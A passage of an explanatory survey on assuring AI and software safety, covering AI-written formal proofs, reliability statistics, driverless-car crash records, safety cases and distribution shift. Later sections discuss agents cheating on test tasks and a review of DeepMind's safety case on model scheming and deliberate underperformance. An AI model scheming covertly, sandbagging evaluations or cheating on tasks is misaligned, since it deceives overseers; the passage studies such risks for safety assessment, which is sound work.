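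### Provable limits on untrusted machines

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, another of the seventeen authors, had gone further in 2023, arguing that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). They reasoned that a system far more intelligent than its makers might get around a safeguard that is merely hard to defeat, but it cannot do what is mathematically impossible.

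In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, an untrusted AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. A simple checker tests the proof, so people don't have to understand the AI or know its intentions. Some researchers propose the same kind of check for neural network verifiers. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend their scheme to physical machines, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or stop working after a set time.

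Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and this part of the argument has held up well. The doubtful step is the one from programs to machines. Even if a proof shows that the software in a lock rejects every wrong password, someone could still drill through the door, because the model used in the proof does not include drills.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody would obtain strong guarantees of this kind about the physical world in the near term. He accepts that formal verification works well for software, and gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson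 cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

Dickson's basic premise is that a proof needs a complete set of rules to reason from. A programming language can have one, but physics, chemistry and biology, as scientists use them, do not. Omohundro replies that known physics already covers everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in experiment. That may well be right, but it doesn't help much, since nobody can calculate how a tyre will grip from the equations for electrons. Over-approximation is a better reply, because it requires only limits that contain the true behaviour. Somebody still has to know those limits, and while engineers know them fairly well for brakes and bridges, nobody knows them for a new virus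 in a human body.

The virus matters because proponents offer DNA synthesis as a use for their methods. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders of the proposals answer that nobody needs to simulate a body, only to prove that a synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. That is a claim about the machine's control software, and engineers could plausibly prove it. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list.

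Even perfect rules would need accurate data to start from. Dickson's example is a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, which took a team at Google several years, filled 1.4 petabytes and covered about a millionth of the organ. A verifier can avoid the need for exact data by starting from a set of possible states and proving the property for all of them, as bound propagation does with the inputs of a neural network. This approach has the same problem with loose bounds. In a system like the weather, where small differences grow quickly, the set soon includes almost every possible state, and the verifier can prove very little about next month's weather.

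Some harms are also hard to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people with the wrong caption, and a chatbot's developers cannot know what a user will do with its answer. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server. The usual response is to specify permitted actions instead. "Contact only these three servers" is exact, and a verifier can prove that a system follows it. This works for a system with a narrow job, but as the job gets broader, such a rule forbids more of it.

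Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. A user can check a program by comparing it bit by bit with the proved version. A chip would need a detailed physical inspection, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can inspect neither the program nor the chip.

Dickson expected AI to help with writing proofs, but he doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before it became superintelligent. AI has since improved enough that both predictions can be tested.

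### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by David Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. Mathematicians were to design languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and a machine-learning team was to build AI that could use them. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the call for that team, offering £18 million to a single organisation.

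ARIA never chose a team. In November 2025 it explained that it had stopped the selection shortly before applications were due to close, because the programme's leaders thought it more likely than not that they would select nobody (ARIA, 2025). The last four or five frontier models had improved so quickly that the leaders expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

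As an example of this progress, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programme's revised plan is to build an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and models.

The programme now has £59 million in funding. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were meant to produce a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. Several of these projects have closed, including one at Edinburgh on the core representation for the whole programme. Others are still active, such as an Oxford project on certifying AI agents.

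ARIA's latest funding is for cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security-critical software in eight-week cycles, with machine-checked proofs of the software's main security properties under stated assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the funding as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and adds that a separate team will attack the products with AI tools. ARIA still wants to verify "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls machinery, but Dickson's objections are weakest for cybersecurity, because software has exact rules and its developers can inspect all of it.

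### Proofs for 239 test entry points

In the largest test of AI-written proofs so far, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude and its human collaborators turned these tests, which check only the inputs that are tried, into specifications that cover every input under 64 megabytes. On each input, the program must exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The number of such inputs has more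 than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant, the small core program that checks each step, accepted them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

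Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof covers the repaired program, so users of the old version have no guarantee until they install the fix.

The world model is a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is an open design for processor instructions whose rules are exact enough to write down in full. The model assumes that each program runs as a single thread, contains all its library code and has a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET notes that the model leaves out multithreading, code that a program loads while running, and hardware faults.

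Most desktop computers and servers do not use RISC-V. A compiler turns the same library into different instructions for an x86 processor, so the proofs do not carry over. The security firm Zellic has begun to work on x86 directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof that covers everything a Linux process does as it runs one x86 program, and describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V.

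These libraries are ordinary programs that people wrote line by line, and they contain no trained weights. Claude, a neural network, wrote the proofs, but nobody proved anything about Claude. The project is good evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that people can use proofs from an AI without trusting the AI, but it is not evidence that anyone can prove a learned system safe.

### What cheap proofs leave to do

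If AI can write proofs with little effort, other parts of verification should become the main difficulty. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has already shifted to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that does this work for clients, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

The specifications for the 239 proofs took very little work, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests and "does not crash" means much the same for every program. But that property is easy to specify because it is weak, so the proofs are not a real counterexample. A library that returned the wrong answer every time would pass, provided that it exited normally and broke none of its own assertions.

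To prove stronger properties, Claude needed a specification of correct behaviour. For the compression library zlib, Claude proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to a standard that engineers had published decades earlier. Python has no such standard. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check whether that description matched real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all edge cases that were already known. The evidence that the proof applies to the Python people use therefore comes from testing.

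Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents write the model as well. The agents translated CPython's functions line by line into Lean, another proof language, and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project has covered 16 per cent of CPython. It has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

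This counts against the idea that people will always have to write the models, and against Dickson's doubt that AI would help with them before it was superintelligent. However, the agents had an unusual advantage because they could run the real CPython as often as they liked and compare every answer with the copy's. Nobody can rerun a hospital ward or a motorway from exactly the same starting point. Copying CPython also makes CPython's behaviour the specification, so a proof can show what the program does but not whether its designers should have wanted that.

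Faults in verified software tend to lie outside what the proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib. The post, which jmason.ie (2026) quotes, reports 105 million runs without a memory error in the verified program. The test did find two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program needs to run, and the other let an attacker make the program stop working.

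Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. The two firms are in open dispute, and this is Symbolic Software's account. The model of a processor can also be wrong. Researchers who verified xv6, a small operating system, found 11 bugs in it and another in the formal model of RISC-V they were using.

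Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been proved. Keles approves of proofs about compiled binaries because they remove the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language, though people still have to trust the models of the machine and of Linux. When humans wrote the proofs, readers could assume that nobody would spend years proving something trivial. They can no longer assume this, because proofs take so little effort to produce with AI.

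The proof checker can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. The post argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but that readers of AI-written code have to run some tests first, and that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

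### Whether safety is undecidable

Some critics object that nobody can verify advanced AI because safety is undecidable. A property of programs is undecidable if no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that every property of what programs compute is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do.

For safety, the argument works like this. Suppose that a program S could determine whether any given program is safe, meaning that it never performs some forbidden action. Take any program A, seal it off so that it cannot perform the action itself, and build a new program B:

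1. Run A.
2. If A finishes, perform the forbidden action.

B is safe exactly when A runs forever, so applying S to B would show whether A ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so S cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a procedure that accepts any program, always answers and is always right, but it allows proofs about particular programs. Omohundro replies that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems for verification. For example, they can forbid loops without a fixed limit or require a proof with every program. A computer can always check a written proof, even when no general procedure could have found it. However, the checker rejects some safe programs because nobody has managed to prove them safe. A system can then block the program or switch to a simple verified fallback.

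Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. The 239 programs in Anthropic's project had a fixed amount of memory and inputs under 64 megabytes, so each run must either end or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. A computer could in principle settle every case by trying it, although no real computer could finish. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of steps, so the theorem doesn't prevent us from verifying one either. The enormous number of combinations of ReLU cases is what limits verifiers of neural networks.

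Undecidability matters more for AI agents that write and run their own programs, because an agent's future behaviour then includes that of any program it might write. A designer could make the agent prove each program safe before running it. The amount of useful work the agent could then do would depend on how often it can find a proof. The materials Anthropic is publishing include entry-point specifications that Claude could not prove. Some of the specified programs may never crash, but a strict checker would still reject them.

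## What testing and operating records can show

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still run it many times and count its failures. They don't need a world model for this, because they can test the system in its real surroundings. This works well for frequent failures, but rare ones, such as the fatal failures of aircraft and cars, take an enormous number of trials to rule out.

### The rule of three

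Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To see which values of p fit a clean record, find the one that gives such a record only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

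p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n tests without a failure would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. This rule gives the limit of 3 in 10,000 for the lane-keeping car that passed 10,000 tests. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

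One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, the trial count restarts at zero.

The trials also have to resemble real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a neural network's failure rate as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, based on how often each input occurs in operation. Engineers call this set of frequencies the operational profile. If testers draw cases in other proportions, they measure the failure rate for a different use, and even an accurate measurement goes out of date when conditions change. Trials can also easily fail to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from one drive on a sunny afternoon, for example, are closer to one trial than to 10,000.

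### Three billion hours

Civil aviation has one of the strictest targets. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is roughly one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to about 340 years.

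In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways to estimate very low failure rates without impractically long tests. Engineers can plot how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extend the curve to predict later failure rates. But to estimate a rate of one failure per billion hours, they still have to wait for failures that are almost that rare.

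Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on only one input in 100 million. In practice, separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If just 1% of one version's failures occur on inputs where the other also fails, the two fail together on one input in a million. Butler and Finelli concluded that demonstrating enough independence would take as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid by using several versions.

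Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If a tester initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). A system that has run without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without one. To be 95 per cent confident that the next billion hours will be free of failures, the tester would first need 19 billion hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, raised the level of reliability that engineers could demonstrate, but not by enough.

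In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

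That only shows that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it is widely accepted that they should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, because the public would not tolerate machines causing thousands of deaths a year. Showing a hundredfold improvement the same way would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

### What prior evidence can add

Regulators approve aircraft software, and its safety record suggests they are right to. They can do so because tests are only part of their evidence. Before the tests, engineers analyse what could go wrong, verify the software against its specification and write down why it should be safe. If they have done this perfectly, the software has no dangerous fault, so it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs.

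Conservative Bayesian inference combines confidence in this work with the test results. Let θ be the probability, judged before testing, that the software has no dangerous fault. The method assumes nothing about how often the software would fail if it did have one. Suppose faulty software would get through n hours of testing with probability x. Given a clean test, the chance of a further 10n hours without failure is:

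(θ + (1 − θ)x¹¹) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

A fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up in the tests. A fault that causes extremely rare ones will probably stay hidden for the next 10n hours as well. The worst case lies in between, and the method always uses it. Doing the same for a further n hours gives these lower limits:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Chance of another n hours without failure, at worst | Chance of another 10n hours without failure, at worst |
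|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The row for 95 per cent fits Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that after n hours without a failure, another 10n are likely. But someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of another 10n hours without a failure at only 9 per cent.

Most of this confidence comes from the prior. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the software is free of dangerous faults, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that it will run without failure, even before any tests. Ten thousand hours without failure raise the forecast for the next 100,000 hours by little more than a percentage point. If the engineers were too confident in their analysis, the forecast is too high by nearly as much.

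Engineers can reduce the initial testing further by gathering evidence as the fleet grows, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so the engineers may need confidence in only 100,000 hours of flight, and 10,000 hours of tests are enough for that. The first year's flights then support a forecast for the second, when more aircraft are flying. This depends on the software staying much the same from year to year. If the original analysis missed a fault, passengers may be on board when it appears.

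The prior evidence must show that the software probably has no dangerous fault, and it must be independent of the tests so that they are not counted twice. That claim is hard to defend for a trained network. Bensalem and colleagues write that its failures are "too easy to find" for anyone to suppose it perfect, and that training cannot remove some errors, for instance when two people would label the same image differently. A typical network therefore falls in the first row of the table, where the method gives no guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise suggest that systems with learned components may be ineligible for the method. A formal proof could supply a strong prior for one property over one set of inputs, but it would still be necessary to show that the system will receive only those inputs.

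### Driverless cars and human drivers

Ordinary crashes happen often enough to measure their rate without a prior. The largest record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, from 2021 to 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet drive. All three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

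The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. During those years, operators of automated cars had to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving automated cars from all companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo car. They counted every "maybe" as a crash, which errs toward overcounting Waymo's crashes.

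| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio of the rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Car is hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
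| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall result, 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile, is too large to be due to chance. The figure for cyclists is compatible with anything from a rate 62 per cent lower than that of human drivers to one more than three times as high. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure rests on only two Waymo crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

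Waymo's own, more recent comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. Its researchers had put earlier versions through peer review, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure compares three crashes with the 58 predicted by Waymo's benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exact.

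The human benchmark is the most debatable part of these studies. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. But Waymo counts any alleged injury in its own crashes, which raises the rate for its cars too.

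Across all cities, the two methods give similar reductions in injury crashes, 81 and 82 per cent. Even a comparison unfair to Waymo, using its own higher figure for its cars (0.67 per million miles) and Teoh and colleagues' lower figure for humans (1.49), gives the cars 55 per cent fewer injury crashes, though the years and cities do not quite match. Any reasonable choice of benchmark seems unlikely to reverse the result.

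Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with them shows whether replacing today's average driving with Waymo's reduces crashes, which is what matters for public health. The United Nations lane-keeping regulation sets a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver, which neither comparison tests. Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo comes closer to that standard by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than the recent models.

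Another complication is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off also fell by 82 per cent. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference.

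Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none among the driverless cars, but at the human rate 50 million miles would have produced only about 1.1. Human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. In 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six. One fatal crash over those miles would be significantly below the human rate but two would not, so a single collision could change the conclusion. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths in that distance.

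None of this applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but they could not calculate a rate because only Waymo had published its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage, so it can cover every company that reports crashes. This method can show, for example, that a smaller share of crashes happens at junctions, but it cannot show whether the cars crash less often.

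Waymo's record also combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and the newest version has driven only some of them. The cars can get help from a remote human, so the record reflects the performance of the software and people together.

### Failure rates of language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks by operating software. Testers often measure the agents' failures on scenarios they designed themselves. In a hypothetical test with 25 such scenarios, one agent cheats on its tasks in 1 per cent of runs and another in 60 per cent.

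Waymo's cars covered their miles in ordinary use, carrying passengers or driving between trips. The 25 scenarios in the example are not a sample of what people ask agents to do, so a rate of 1 per cent wouldn't mean that one ordinary task in 100 ends in cheating. The real rate could be much lower if most tasks offer no temptation to cheat, or higher if people often give agents a kind of task that the scenarios leave out. The figures would be more useful for comparing the two agents, since a gap between 1 and 60 per cent on the same scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance.

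More runs would make each rate more precise but would not fix this, because repeated runs of one scenario resemble one another. Even if a tester drew 25 scenarios at random from ordinary use and an agent cheated in none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/25, so the agent might still cheat in about one kind of situation in eight. To lower that bound to one in a thousand, the tester would need 3,000 different scenarios.

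### How a safety case turns evidence into a decision

A safety case sets out the reasons for deciding whether evidence from tests and operating records is good enough to release a system, so that others can check them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which consists of facts such as test results; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

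For a driverless taxi, the top claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on the surface streets of Phoenix. The developer could divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the taxi injures people less often than careful drivers do, and that its brakes still work when a computer fails. The crash record would support the claim about injuries, and engineering tests would support the claim about brakes.

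Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument. One is that the crash record comes mostly from older software, and another is that the benchmark it is compared with includes drunk drivers. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies. Any remaining doubt is residual risk, and the developer should estimate it, explain why it is tolerable and tell the person who has to accept it.

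Statistics can inform this last step but cannot settle it, because deciding how much risk is reasonable is a value judgement. Waymo, for example, uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. It treats the crash record, which the first driverless cars did not have, as a later check on whether that process works.

One argument for accepting more risk is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than holding them back for years until they were much better. But the public may react to individual crashes rather than to total harm. Teoh and colleagues point out that two notorious crashes, involving an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise car in 2023, were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

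Engineers developed safety cases for machines with fixed designs and known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues explain why language models fit this pattern badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard in advance. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, so for these a safety case can claim only that the model is "no worse than what we use now", rather than "safe". A company may also build its product on another firm's model. If that firm changes the model without notice, the company's evidence may describe a version that is no longer in use.

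### What outsiders could check in Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to do such harm inside the company, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of its own position and surroundings. The company's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

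*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this case by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the case at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. Bloomfield co-authored Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the many departures they found from its format are unsurprising, and their objections to the content carry more weight.

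The reviewers could follow the argument and assess the tests, whose code Google DeepMind had released. They found moderate support for the claim that the model was not especially stealthy on those tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that it lacked the necessary stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. They also saw no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, which would make a capable model look harmless.

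The reviewers could not find out whether anyone had used Google DeepMind's safety case to decide on the model's release, or whether it was a research exercise. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the network alone or the network with tools and memory. "Internal deployment" might have meant one team or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable, so outsiders had no estimate to evaluate.

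The reviewers' main factual objection is to the premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing such harm. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update passed the company's own checks without anyone having to hide anything. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

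The faulty update is a good counterexample to the idea that oversight reliably catches harmful changes. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the update was an honest mistake and a saboteur would have to make a deliberate fault look accidental. That takes some stealth, though probably less than the best humans have. The reviewers' second example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below their own threshold for severe harm.

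Even a complete safety case would help little if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. AI can now write a document that seems coherent but that nobody has thought through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they do and don't understand, and whether the gaps matter. Examiners would then ask them to explain the case, predict what the system will do and say what evidence would change their minds. The team wrote such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but has not yet tried them on anyone.

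## When conditions differ from those tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases used to train or test a system and the mix it receives in use. It can multiply the failure rate even when the system itself has not changed.

Suppose that a car's vision system errs in 0.1 per cent of clear cases and 10 per cent of foggy ones. If 1 per cent of cases are foggy, the overall error rate is:

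0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.2%

The operator then moves the cars to a coast where 30 per cent of cases are foggy:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10% ≈ 3.1%

The system's error rate in each kind of weather is unchanged, but its overall error rate is about 15 times as high. An operator who knew the error rate in each kind of weather and the local share of fog could have predicted this increase, but one who knew only the combined error rate of 0.2 per cent could not. The prediction also assumes that fog on the coast is no thicker than the fog in the tests.

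### What can change

Statisticians describe a mix of cases as a probability distribution over inputs x and correct answers y. They can split it in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer when the input is x.

If P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift. The move to the coast is an example, because the cameras record more foggy images but a pedestrian in fog should still be labeled a pedestrian.

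In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent, but the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. For example, an AI system that reads scans might raise an alarm for 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 20 of every 1,000 people are ill, it raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so 16 per cent are correct. A doctor who has learned to trust the alarms in the clinic will trust them far too much in the screening programme.

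The relation between inputs and answers can also change on its own. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to someone else. The new user receives different messages, which is a change in P(x). The new user may also want newsletters that everyone else reported as spam, so the right answer for the same message changes. Tian (2024) calls this second change posterior drift. It is the hardest change to notice from the inputs alone, because they may look ordinary.

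### Losses at new hospitals

Medicine has good examples, since hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

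A network trained on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.93 on new images from those two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana. In three of five such comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from the outside hospital.

Zech and colleagues also found a likely reason. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of the NIH images, and a network could identify which of the two an image came from with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would by itself have scored 0.86. Some of the 0.93 may therefore have come from recognising the hospital, which would not help with images from Indiana.

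Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) studied a model for predicting sepsis that Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 in about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis.

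Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, which may explain some of the gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift. But for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' records before using it.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

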